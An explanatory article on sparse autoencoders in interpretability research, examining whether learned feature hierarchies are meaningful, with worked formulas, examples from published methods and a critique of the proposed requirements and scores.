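# What a meaningful feature hierarchy in a sparse autoencoder must satisfy, and why there is no agreed standard

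## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of a feature hierarchy

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active features, where each feature ideally stands for one concept that a person can name. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand how trained networks work. A trained SAE has thousands, sometimes millions, of features in no particular order. Several groups have therefore tried to arrange the features in a hierarchy, where a parent feature such as "punctuation mark" stands above child features such as "comma" and "question mark".

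### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector for every token, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers called activations. Image models produce similar vectors for a picture or for a patch of one. Each position in the vector is called a neuron. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour an explanation called superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction, or pattern of activations across all the neurons, and only a few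 concepts are present at a time.

An SAE is a device for finding such directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number per feature. Its decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of $x$. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of weights, and $b$ and $b_e$ are vectors of offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so the activation $f_i(x)$ of each of the $m$ features is either zero (inactive) or positive (active). The decoder direction $d_i$ is a vector of length one in the same space as $x$. It is what feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ per unit of activation. Suppose only two features are active on a particular comma, a "punctuation" feature at 3 and a "legal text" feature at 1. The reconstruction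 is then $b$ plus three times the punctuation direction plus the legal text direction.

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions over a very large sample (8 billion activation vectors for Bricken and colleagues) to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the SAE could reconstruct $x$ from hundreds of features at once, and the result would be hard to interpret.

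The penalty also shrinks feature activations. If we ignore the offsets and the input is exactly $a$ times one feature's direction, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest when the activation $f$ is $a - \lambda/2$ rather than the true value $a$. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, give this shrinkage as a reason why SAEs with this penalty may miss subtle but important concepts.

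Many later SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and fix the number of active features instead. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so its main loss is just the reconstruction error. One drawback is that simple and complex inputs get the same $k$. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, averaging $k$ per input, so the count can vary between inputs.

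An SAE's dictionary size, $m$, is its number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. L0 is the number of features active on an input, usually given as an average. Most of the SAEs compared in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) had 6,144 features and an L0 of 64, so about one feature in a hundred was active at a time. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead use L0 for the share of activations that are zero, so a high L0 in their tables means a sparse SAE, the reverse of the usual meaning.

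To compare two features, researchers often take the cosine similarity of their decoder directions,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The values in between have no fixed meaning. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, counted a feature of a larger SAE as overlapping with one in a smaller SAE from a similarity of 0.7 upwards when they studied the language model GPT-2, and from 0.4 upwards for Gemma 2.

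An SAE returns only numbers and directions. People, or another language model, then look at the inputs on which a feature is most active and summarize them with a concept label such as "punctuation". That label can be wrong even when the feature itself is well defined.

### Feature splitting

Training SAEs of several sizes on the same layer first suggested a hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues found that their SAE with 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their SAE with 4,096 features had three, which together covered roughly the same inputs, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They used the term feature splitting for cases where several narrower features in a larger SAE replace a broad feature in a smaller one.

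Of the three base64 features, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The pattern in the third was not obvious until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It responded most strongly to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

The base64 features form only a rough family tree, with the general base64 feature at the top. The division between letters and digits probably comes from how text is split into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so the character after a single-digit token is usually not a digit. This helps the model predict the next token, but few people asked to list the kinds of base64 would think of it. The supposed parent is also in a different SAE from its children, and the larger SAE has no feature for base64 as a whole. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka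 Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) treats that loss as a defect, because the language model may well use the general concept. The links between SAEs of different sizes do not generally form a tree either. When Bricken and colleagues traced features for writing about mathematics and physics through their SAEs, they saw features both split and merge from one size to the next.

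Researchers interpret feature splitting differently. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of clustered, fine features, and that a smaller dictionary summarises that set. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, go further, taking splitting as direct evidence that the model's own representation is hierarchical.

Leask and colleagues suggest that the training objective can explain some cases of splitting. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, two of which are active on a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. Sparsity favours the second arrangement even if the model treats colour and shape as entirely independent. Some features in their larger SAEs did resemble several features of the smaller one at once,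 as "blue square" would. A "blue square" feature looks like a child of "blue" because it is narrower, but the training objective has produced it, and the model need not contain a matching unit. Splitting alone is not enough to show which account is correct.

### What a hierarchy would be good for

The most immediate use of a feature hierarchy is navigating a large set of features. The AI company Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, as Willison noted in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Those related to sycophancy included one for "yeah, me too" empathy, one for sycophantic praise and one for sarcastic praise. A parent feature for sycophancy would group these three together, which a flat list does not do.

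Another use is steering, in which a researcher raises or lowers a feature's activation to change what the model does. Grandien and colleagues point out that with a flat dictionary, steering a broad concept requires finding and changing many features. With a hierarchy, a researcher could change the parent feature and its descendants would change automatically. But any feature placed under the wrong parent would change too.

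Someone auditing a model must choose how detailed its features should be. Bricken and colleagues suggested starting with a coarse set of features to see the broad categories of a model's behaviour, then moving to a finer set for the subtleties, much as they had done with base64. Zaigrajew and colleagues used SAE features to look for gender bias in a classifier of celebrity photographs. In that kind of audit, one might look first at gender and only later at particular hairstyles or accessories. A researcher who wants both levels of detail currently trains SAEs of several sizes and evaluates each. Bussmann and colleagues say this uses a lot of resources and would rather have one SAE that contains both general and specific features.

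Another motive for a feature hierarchy is to save computation. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a vector cannot encode "corgi" without also encoding "dog". If that holds, an SAE can skip all the dog breeds whenever "dog" is inactive, so even a very large dictionary takes little compute to run.

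### Hierarchies from training and hierarchies recovered afterwards

Researchers obtain a hierarchy either by building it into the SAE's training or by recovering it from a finished SAE. Four designs build in the links themselves, so that the trained SAE comes with a list of parents and children:

- H-SAE, by Muchane and colleagues, gives each top-level feature its own small autoencoder of child features.
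- The forest HSAE of Luo and colleagues trains several SAEs of growing size together and links each feature to at most one parent in the next smaller SAE. (Its inventors call it simply HSAE; "forest" keeps it apart from H-SAE.)
- Tree SAE, which Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Tree SAE*, lets a child activate only if its assigned parent does.
- AG-SAE, which Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allows a feature to have no parent, one parent or several, and works the links out again as the features change.

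Four other designs shape the features during training without recording which belongs under which:

- The nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues makes its first features rebuild the input alone, then together with successively larger sets.
- The nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues rebuilds the input at several levels of sparsity at once.
- The matching-pursuit SAE, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, picks features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over.
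- EWG-SAE, by Li and Ren, sorts features into fixed groups that do not nest.

Much of this work responds to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over inputs that a general one should also cover.

For these last four, as for an ordinary SAE, researchers have to recover the hierarchy graph after training. They usually run the SAE on a large sample of inputs and link two features if one is active on nearly all the inputs where the other is. Bricken and colleagues similarly linked features across SAEs of different sizes if the features' activations matched closely enough. A claim about the hierarchy in a Matryoshka SAE is therefore about both its training and the recovery rule.

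Either route produces links easily. Grandien and colleagues ran a recovery rule of this kind on a plain TopK SAE for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Nothing in that SAE's training encouraged a hierarchy, yet the rule found about 3,000 links among some 2,100 features, roughly a third of the dictionary. Their H-SAE had 361 parents with 16 children each, which makes 5,776 links, a number fixed by the architecture regardless of the data. On their measure, hardly any of those children were more specific than their parents. The only exception was the matching-pursuit SAE, which produced no links on CLIP. A different similarity measure did produce links for it, but they had no apparent meaning either.

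Individual links can be just as odd. In one of their own Tree SAEs, Cao and colleagues found a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that was active on every input where a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. Under the usual rule, the time feature is the parent of the political one. Shen and colleagues observe that the scores researchers normally report for an SAE cover reconstruction, sparsity and the quality of single features. Those scores would not expose such a link, so an SAE can do well on all of them and still have a misleading hierarchy.

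An SAE will almost always yield some links, so the difficulty is saying what makes them meaningful. Grandien and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there were no agreed requirements, and that each method had its own criteria and its own way of testing them.

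## What a parent-child link can mean

Researchers who disagree about whether a feature hierarchy is meaningful may have different relations in mind. In papers on SAEs, a link between a parent and a child can stand for any of these:

- A kind and a broader kind: a poodle is a dog.
- A part and its whole: a wheel is part of a car.
- An aspect and its subject: Grandien and colleagues place "tennis racket" under "tennis", though a racket is not a kind of tennis.
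- Logical implication: whenever the child feature is active, the parent feature is active too.
- Co-occurrence: the two features are often active together, for whatever reason.

Kind, part and aspect are relations between concepts, while implication and co-occurrence are relations between activations. Most methods rely on the latter two because researchers can count activations directly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines a hierarchy by implication alone. Its definition covers "algebra" under "math", which most people would call a hierarchy. It also covers the word "short" under "starts with S", because the word always starts with S, even though being short is not a kind of starting with S.

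When a parent-child link means that the child implies the parent, it can reverse an ordinary hierarchy. Almost every photograph of a whole car shows a wheel, but many photographs of wheels show bicycles, so "wheel" is the parent and "car" the child, the reverse of a list of car parts. With places, the part is the child of the whole, because a text about Paris is usually also about France. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) looked for parent and child features in three hierarchies, built on prefixes, geography and species. Only the species hierarchy is about kinds in the ordinary sense, but in all three the child implies the parent.

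A single learned hierarchy can also mix different kinds of relations. In a nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE trained on CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a "birds" feature with "chickens" below it, and roosters, hens and eggs below that. Roosters and hens are birds, but eggs are not. Angels were also under "birds", probably because of their wings and feathers. Another parent, "pool", had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards as children. These look little alike, but CLIP learned partly from text, and English uses the same word for a swimming pool and a game of pool. All these links might help someone browsing the features, but suppressing "birds" and everything below it would also suppress eggs and angels.

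Mere co-occurrence is hard to distinguish from a real parent-child link. Peng and colleagues imagine a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. If every tree in a dataset stood by a sidewalk, "tree" would imply "sidewalk", and a rule based on implication would wrongly make "sidewalk" the parent of "tree". Adding a few photographs of forests would break the link. If sidewalks also never appeared without trees, no method could separate the two concepts from that data.

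### The same ambiguity in semantic networks

AI researchers ran into this problem long before SAEs. Semantic networks store knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links, and the most common label was "is-a". Brachman (1983), in *What IS-A Is and Isn't*, catalogued the ways people interpreted that link and showed that it had different meanings in systems that looked very similar. He suggested breaking "is-a" into its separate meanings and building networks from those instead.

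*Aspects of the Taxonomic Relation in the Biomedical Domain* (Burgun and Bodenreider, 2001) lists six meanings from Brachman's catalogue just for links between two general concepts: subset and superset, generalisation and specialisation, kind-of, conceptual containment, role value restriction, and set and prototype. Some of these are similar. Conceptual containment means that one definition includes another, as the definition of "triangle" includes "polygon". Set and prototype differs more, since it relates a whole class to its typical member. Part-whole relations have also been confused with class inclusion. Winston and colleagues (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, observed that even psychological studies of class inclusion had often used parts and wholes as examples.

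Burgun and Bodenreider give an example of a misleading link from the UMLS, a large American collection of medical vocabularies. It contained the link "Addison's disease is an autoimmune disease", which is true of many cases but not all. The link therefore wrongly implies that tuberculous Addison's disease is autoimmune. It really meant "is generally a", and links with that meaning can't be reliably combined to infer new ones.

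Hierarchies recovered from SAEs have the same weakness, because the usual rule allows exceptions. Grandien and colleagues link two features if the parent is active on at least 90% of the child's inputs, weighted by how active the child is. Suppose an "Addison's disease" feature is active at the same strength on 1,000 inputs, "autoimmune disease" is active on 900 of them, and "tuberculous Addison's disease" is active only on 50 of the other 100. The rule makes "autoimmune disease" the parent of "Addison's disease", and "Addison's disease" the parent of "tuberculous Addison's disease", even though the first and last features are never active together.

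The UMLS also treated "hip dislocation" as a synonym of "acquired hip dislocation", because most hip dislocations are injuries. This made "congenital hip dislocation" a child of the acquired kind. SAE labels carry a similar risk, because the inputs that activate a feature most strongly may be only its most typical cases. If a parent's label describes only those cases, a correctly placed child can seem to be under the wrong parent.

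### One parent or several

Grandien and colleagues define a hierarchy as a directed graph without cycles over some of an SAE's features, so each link runs from a parent to a child and no feature can be its own ancestor. A child may have several parents. They also remove redundant links, so if "animal" is above "dog" and "dog" is above "poodle", there is no direct link from "animal" to "poodle". Removing them makes the graph easier to read but hides the problem with Addison's disease, since a missing direct link may mean either that a chain of other links already implies the relation or that the relation never held.

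Features often have several parents. A tree always has fewer links than features, but the graph from the plain TopK SAE for CLIP has about 900 more links than features, even excluding redundant links. For EWG-SAE, Grandien and colleagues found 2,641 links among 974 features, an average of 2.7 parents per feature. Some of these links are probably spurious, but a tree would have to discard most of them regardless of which are spurious.

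The forest HSAE and Tree SAE allow each feature only one parent, but they choose it differently. In the forest HSAE, Luo and colleagues assign each feature the most similar parent in the next smaller SAE, normally by comparing encoder vectors, and repeat this every 5,000 training steps. In Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues store each feature's parent as an index. From time to time, they move children that have stopped activating to parents with a large reconstruction error, where another child could be useful. A moved child must then learn a suitable concept during training.

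The effect on a concept with two natural parents depends on whether both parents are present at once. Blue and square are always both present in a "blue square", so either kind of tree can place the feature under "blue" without changing when it is active, and loses only the link to "square". A graph that allows a feature to have several parents would keep both links.

A racket is a harder case, because it may belong to tennis or squash. If "racket" is under "tennis" in a Tree SAE, it cannot activate on a picture of squash unless "tennis" activates too, so the SAE would need another racket feature under "squash". In the forest HSAE, the racket feature can still activate on squash, but the hierarchy does not show its connection to squash. Allowing several parents does not help much. If 60% of the racket pictures show tennis and 40% show squash, neither sport comes near the 90% threshold, so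 the racket gets no parent unless there is also a feature for racket sports.

The UMLS uses a compromise. Its 134 broad types form trees in which each type has one parent, but an individual concept can belong to two types. This keeps the upper levels simple by allowing double membership only at the bottom.

### How many features a hierarchy must include

Luo and colleagues leave the least similar 20% of child features without a parent by default, because some concepts are independent and giving them parents would make the hierarchy incoherent. That reason is sensible, but they chose the 20% figure rather than measuring it from language. Cao and colleagues give every feature a place, attaching those without a real parent to an imaginary root that represents no concept.

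In a recovered hierarchy, clean-up rules determine which features are included. Grandien and colleagues discard features that are active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images. They then drop top-level features with fewer than five descendants, and any feature whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary. After this filtering, their graphs for CLIP included 16% of EWG-SAE's features and 54% of the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE's. H-SAE's hierarchy, by contrast, always includes every feature.

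These shares matter when researchers compare methods. Grandien and colleagues average their scores over the features, links or parents in the graph, so features outside it do not count against an SAE. A graph with fifty excellent links could therefore score higher than one with five thousand fairly good ones. H-SAE's weakest links, by contrast, all count. Grandien and colleagues' definition sets no minimum size for the graph, and it is hard to see how it could without some idea of how many concepts belong in a hierarchy. Human taxonomies also have concepts that fit none of their narrower categories. The UMLS files "corridor" directly under manufactured objects because the only narrower types there are medical devices, research devices and clinical drugs.

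### Specialisation and composition

If a parent-child link means implication, the "blue square" feature that Leask and colleagues use as an example is a child of both "blue" and "square". A tree allows it only one parent, and there is no good reason to prefer either. In their imagined larger SAE, it has no parent, because the nine combinations have replaced the separate colours and shapes. One could also argue that it is a composition of two concepts that happen to appear together rather than a hierarchical feature.

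A rough way to tell composition from specialisation is to remove the parent from the child and see whether what remains applies elsewhere. "Blue square" without "blue" leaves "square", which also applies to red things. "Poodle" without "dog" leaves the traits that distinguish poodles from other dogs, most of which don't apply elsewhere. The distinction is not sharp, since sheep have curly coats too.

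The geometry gives a more precise test. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length one, and an input contains blue at strength $a$ and square at strength $c$. A single "blue square" feature halfway between them can get no closer than a squared error of

$$\frac{(a-c)^2}{2}.$$

This error is zero only if the two strengths are equal. If blue is at 3 and square is at 1, the squared error is 2, out of a total squared length of 10. The combined feature therefore gives an exact reconstruction only if colour and shape always occur in the same proportion. When the proportions vary, an SAE that uses it activates one fewer feature but has a higher reconstruction error.

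Peng and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that a model's representations are built from a set of basic concepts, with at most $K$ of them in any input. If every set of $K$ concepts occurs together, in proportions that vary enough, no other dictionary can describe all the inputs exactly with fewer features per input. The coloured shapes do not contradict the theorem because they do not meet its conditions, since nothing is both blue and red and the strengths never vary. Whether a real language model is closer to the theorem's assumptions or to the example is an empirical question. The theorem is also about exact descriptions, and a real SAE only approximates its inputs.

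A feature can be composed of other features that are not all its parents in the usual sense of broader categories that include it. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and used it to break down a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. "Scientist" and "famous person" are categories that include Einstein, but "Germany" is the country where he was born.

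People also find composed categories useful. Burgun and Bodenreider describe how microbiologists sort bacteria by shape (spheres or rods) and by whether they take up the Gram stain, which gives four groups. These groups help identify a sample, but they were never meant to reflect what the bacteria essentially are. Similarly, listing "blue square" under both "blue" and "square" is fine for navigating a dictionary, whether or not the model has a matching unit.

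### Structures that are not hierarchies

Some relations between features do not fit any hierarchy, even if each feature can have any number of parents. Leask et al. and Luo et al. both mention earlier work on the days of the week, in which SAE features reconstruct activations that lie in a circle. A hierarchy can put all seven days under "day of the week", but they would be interchangeable siblings, with nothing to show that Monday comes between Sunday and Tuesday. Linking each day to the next would keep the order, but after seven links Monday would be its own ancestor, which is impossible in a graph without cycles.

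Analogies also cut across hierarchies. Luo and colleagues recall that in older word models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" roughly equals the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is therefore about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", but no parent-child link represents it. A low hierarchy score for such features may just mean that they have a different structure.

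### Seven requirements

Grandien and colleagues use one broad relation, in which the parent is more general and the child more specific, so a child can be either a kind or an aspect of its parent. They set out seven requirements, drawing on research on taxonomies, semantic networks and SAEs. The requirements fall into three levels: single concepts, the structure of the graph, and co-activation, which is how parents and children activate together on actual inputs.

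| Level | Requirement | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Interpretability | Each feature stands for a concept that people can understand |
| Structure | Hierarchical abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent |
| Structure | Sibling similarity | The children of a parent belong together |
| Co-activation | Activation implication | When a child is active, so is its parent |
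| Co-activation | Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as active as the child |
| Co-activation | Frequent refinement | An active parent usually has an active child |
| Co-activation | Conditional correlation | The parent's activation rises with that of its active children |

The levels depend on one another. Knowing that one feature is more specific than another means little if nobody can tell what they stand for, and a high rate of joint activation is not much use if the features represent unrelated concepts. All seven requirements concern a single trained SAE. They do not cover whether the same hierarchy would appear at another dictionary size, or whether the parent and child have any causal role in what the model does.

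## Coherent concepts: general parents, specific children, related siblings

Three of the seven requirements concern what the features mean: interpretability, hierarchical abstractness and sibling similarity. A person can check a handful of links by looking at the inputs that activate the features. For graphs with thousands of links, Grandien and colleagues use automatic scores, all of which depend on measuring how similar inputs are to one another.

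### Interpretability and the monosemanticity score

A monosemantic feature responds to a single concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a monosemanticity score for image models. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, where a pair counts for more if both images activate the feature strongly:

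$$s(i) = \frac{\sum_{x \neq y} w_i(x)\, w_i(y)\, \cos\big(e(x), e(y)\big)}{\sum_{x \neq y} w_i(x)\, w_i(y)} .$$

Here $w_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on image $x$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The vector $e(x)$ is the image's embedding, which an image encoder produces in such a way that similar images get similar vectors. (Pach and colleagues print the number of pairs as the denominator, but they report scores of up to 1, which are only possible if they divided by the total weight, as Grandien and colleagues do.)

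Suppose a feature is active at full strength on two photographs of parrots and at half strength on one of a ruler. The parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler photograph. The parrot pair has a weight of 1 and the other two pairs 0.5 each, so the score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.45. Without the ruler it would be 0.8.

The scale of the scores depends on which encoder produces the embeddings. CLIP's ordinary neurons, which respond to many unrelated things, score about 0.01 on average with embeddings from DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and 0.48 with embeddings from CLIP. A score of 0.5 is therefore high with DINOv2 but close to random with CLIP.

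To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two features and asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority chose the higher-scoring feature 79% of the time. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement fell to 55.7%, little better than guessing. The question was about coherence, so the study does not show that the score measures how specific a concept is.

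The encoder's mistakes carry over into the score. Grandien and colleagues take embeddings from the same model whose features they are testing. If CLIP gives two unrelated things similar embeddings, a feature that mixes them can still score well. Pach and colleagues mostly avoid this by using DINOv2 to score features from CLIP.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no embeddings. A feature's score is the average similarity between the images that activate it, where similarity is the number of SAE features active on both images divided by the number active on at least one. This seems less suitable for hierarchies, because the score would partly measure whether parents and children are active together. For example, two photographs of hens share one feature if the SAE only has "hen", but three if "bird" and "chicken"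 are also active.

Coherent features do not guarantee a hierarchy either. Pach and colleagues varied how many features an SAE could activate on each image. The average monosemanticity score was highest, at 0.37, with one active feature and fell to 0.07 with 50. But when only one feature can be active, a parent and its child can never be active on the same image. That SAE also explained only 31% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 75% for the SAE with 50 active features.

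For text, researchers often ask a language model to describe a feature, then test how well the description predicts where the feature is active. On such a test, the forest HSAE of Luo and colleagues scored 0.81 at its smallest dictionary size and 0.87 at its largest, so its broad features were only slightly less interpretable than its narrow ones.

### Specificity and the abstractness score

Grandien and colleagues use the monosemanticity score as a stand-in for how general a concept is, because they have no direct measure. They expect "dog" to score lower than "poodle" because pictures of dogs vary more than pictures of poodles. A link from parent $p$ to child $c$ passes if $s(p) < s(c)$, and the abstractness score is the share of links that pass. If the scores were random, half the links would pass.

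A feature can score low because its concept is general, as "animal" does because animals look different from one another. It can also score low because it responds to unrelated things and has no concept at all. Either kind of feature would pass as the parent of almost any coherent feature, so a noisy parent with fifty coherent children would add fifty successful links.

Checking interpretability first should remove noisy parents, but Grandien and colleagues use the monosemanticity score to measure both interpretability and generality. A parent therefore needs a high score to count as interpretable and a low one to count as general, so a cut-off would remove good general features along with the noisy ones.

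Human ratings may separate the two better. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) paid people to look at five images for each feature of an image SAE and rate how consistent the feature was. The raters judged more than half of the features mostly or completely consistent. Features that were active often, which tend to be the general ones, scored only slightly lower than rarer ones. People can apparently recognise a general concept even when its examples look quite different.

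Noise in the children has the opposite effect on the abstractness score. The images suggest that H-SAE's score is near zero because its children are noisy, not because they are more general than their parents. One H-SAE parent responds to the environment and pollution, and another to kitchens and living rooms. Their children have no clear connection to these concepts, and the images that most activate some of the children have nothing obvious in common. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the quality of the child features. Almost every parent-child link fails because the children are close to random, even though the parents are somewhat coherent.

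The nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE also has noisy child features. Grandien and colleagues found that several children of a feature labelled "moroccan" lacked a clear concept, including some that responded to placeholder graphics. They suggest filtering out uninterpretable features before building the graph. Filtering by monosemanticity score might miss the ones that respond to placeholder graphics, however, because those images can look very similar.

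Another weakness is that the abstractness score does not depend on how much the parent's and child's scores differ. A child that scores 0.601 under a parent at 0.600 counts as much as one that scores 0.9. People's judgements barely agreed with differences under 0.1, so many links based on such small differences could be wrong. This matters most deep in the hierarchy, because in the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE, monosemanticity scores rise clearly from the first level to the second but are similar below that.

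Pach and colleagues also compared the score with a biological taxonomy. They trained a nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs labelled by species. The SAE had five groups of features, with sizes based on the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most and recorded the depth of the narrowest category shared by each pair, where 2 means the same phylum, 3 the same class and 4 the same order.

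| Group of features, broadest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth of the shared category | 3.33 | 2.92 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 4.06 |
| Average monosemanticity score | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Both measures rise overall, which gives the stand-in some support. But between the third and fourth groups, the monosemanticity score rises from 0.09 to 0.16 while the depth hardly changes, so the fourth group's features are more coherent but hardly more specific. The comparison is also between whole groups rather than between parents and their own children.

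### Testing the scores on ImageNet

Grandien and colleagues tested their scores on the class hierarchy of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They treated each class as a feature that is active only on its own images. The abstractness score was 0.94, meaning the child scored higher than its parent on 94% of links. Sibling similarity was 0.86.

This shows that the abstractness score works when the hierarchy is correct and every concept is clean. It cannot show whether the score would detect a bad hierarchy, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that it would. ImageNet-1k attaches photographs only to its narrowest classes, so a broader class consists of the photographs in its subclasses. Let $q_c$ be the share of the parent's photographs that belong to child $c$, and let $m_c$ and $m_p$ be the average embeddings of the child and the parent, with every embedding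 scaled to length one. If the children do not overlap, then

$$s(p) = \sum_c q_c\, s(c) - \sum_c q_c\, \|m_c - m_p\|^2 .$$

(This also counts each image paired with itself, which makes little difference with hundreds of images.) The last term cannot be negative, so the parent can never score higher than the average of its children, and it scores lower the less they have in common.

Suppose two photographs from the same class have an average similarity of 0.7. A parent that combines three equally sized dog breeds, with a similarity of 0.6 between breeds, then scores about 0.63. A parent that combines equal numbers of teapots, tigers and lawnmowers, with a similarity of 0.4 between classes, scores 0.5. All six parent-child links pass because both parents score below their children's 0.7, and the nonsensical parent passes by the wider margin. A high abstractness score on ImageNet therefore results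 largely from pooling the children's images, and a random grouping of the same classes could score at least as well.

Learned features are also less tidy than class labels, in ways the ImageNet test doesn't cover. Their activations vary in strength, some features respond to unrelated inputs, and the inputs that activate a parent are rarely just those that activate its children.

### Sibling similarity

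The requirement on siblings is meant to catch groups like the teapots, tigers and lawnmowers. Grandien and colleagues take the 20 inputs on which each child is most active and average their embeddings, giving more weight to stronger activations. Sibling similarity is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of children:

$$\mathrm{sib}(p) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c < c'} \cos(\bar e_c, \bar e_{c'}),$$

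where $n$ is the number of children and $\bar e_c$ is the average embedding for child $c$. With the similarities assumed above, the dog breeds would score about 0.84 and the unrelated classes 0.56. This is a useful distinction that the abstractness score misses.

It should also expose the "asheville" group that Grandien and colleagues found in the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE. The parent mainly responds to birds flying against an open sky. Its children include features for the moon, plants and birds, which have little in common and probably ended up together because they often appear in similar pictures. The label alone would mislead a reader, because Asheville is a city in North Carolina. An automatic method chose it by picking the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to the feature's decoder direction.

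Wittenmayer and colleagues found that this naming method works well for general features but fails for specific ones, so they add the parents' directions to the child's direction before looking up a word. This improves the labels, but they are no longer independent evidence for the links between parent and child, because a name chosen partly from the parent will seem to belong under it.

Siblings are required to share their parent's concept, but the formula does not include the parent. Corgis, poodles and beagles would get the same high score under "tennis" as under "dog". Real hierarchies can fail in a similar way. In Grandien and colleagues' alternative graph for the matching-pursuit SAE, siblings scored 0.80, compared with 0.65 for randomly chosen features, but the abstractness score was only 0.03.

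Noise can also raise sibling similarity. Averaging many unrelated images cancels out their differences and leaves whatever all embeddings have in common. If random images have an average similarity of 0.48, two features that each respond to 20 random images would have a sibling similarity of about 0.95. This may explain why randomly chosen H-SAE features score 0.85 on CLIP, while those of the other SAEs score between 0.58 and 0.65. The H-SAE figure is almost as high as the 0.86 for real siblings in ImageNet. Sibling similarity therefore means little unless it is compared with the similarity of random features from the same SAE, and H-SAE's siblings are hardly more similar than its random features.

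### Near-duplicate siblings

Repeating the same feature is an easy way to get high sibling similarity. Ten copies of "poodle" under "dog" would score close to 1 but add no more to the hierarchy than one copy would. Grandien and colleagues therefore also report the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. It ranges from 0 for features that are never active together to 1 for features that are always active together.

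In the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE for CLIP, about 1,700 features, roughly half of those in the graph, had a Jaccard index above 0.5 with their closest sibling. For DINOv2, it was about 700, or a third. The overlap was mostly at lower levels. On CLIP, the average index with the closest sibling was 0.07 at the top level and between 0.46 and 0.49 at the next three. This SAE has the deepest hierarchy of those compared, but some of that depth may just be repeated concepts.

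Pach and colleagues found far less overlap with a narrower test, which compared only the 16 images that most activated each feature of a nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE. Of 75 million feature pairs, only 20 had a Jaccard index above 0.5. The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different SAEs and most pairs in the second are not siblings. The narrower test could also miss two features that are active on nearly the same inputs but most strongly on different ones.

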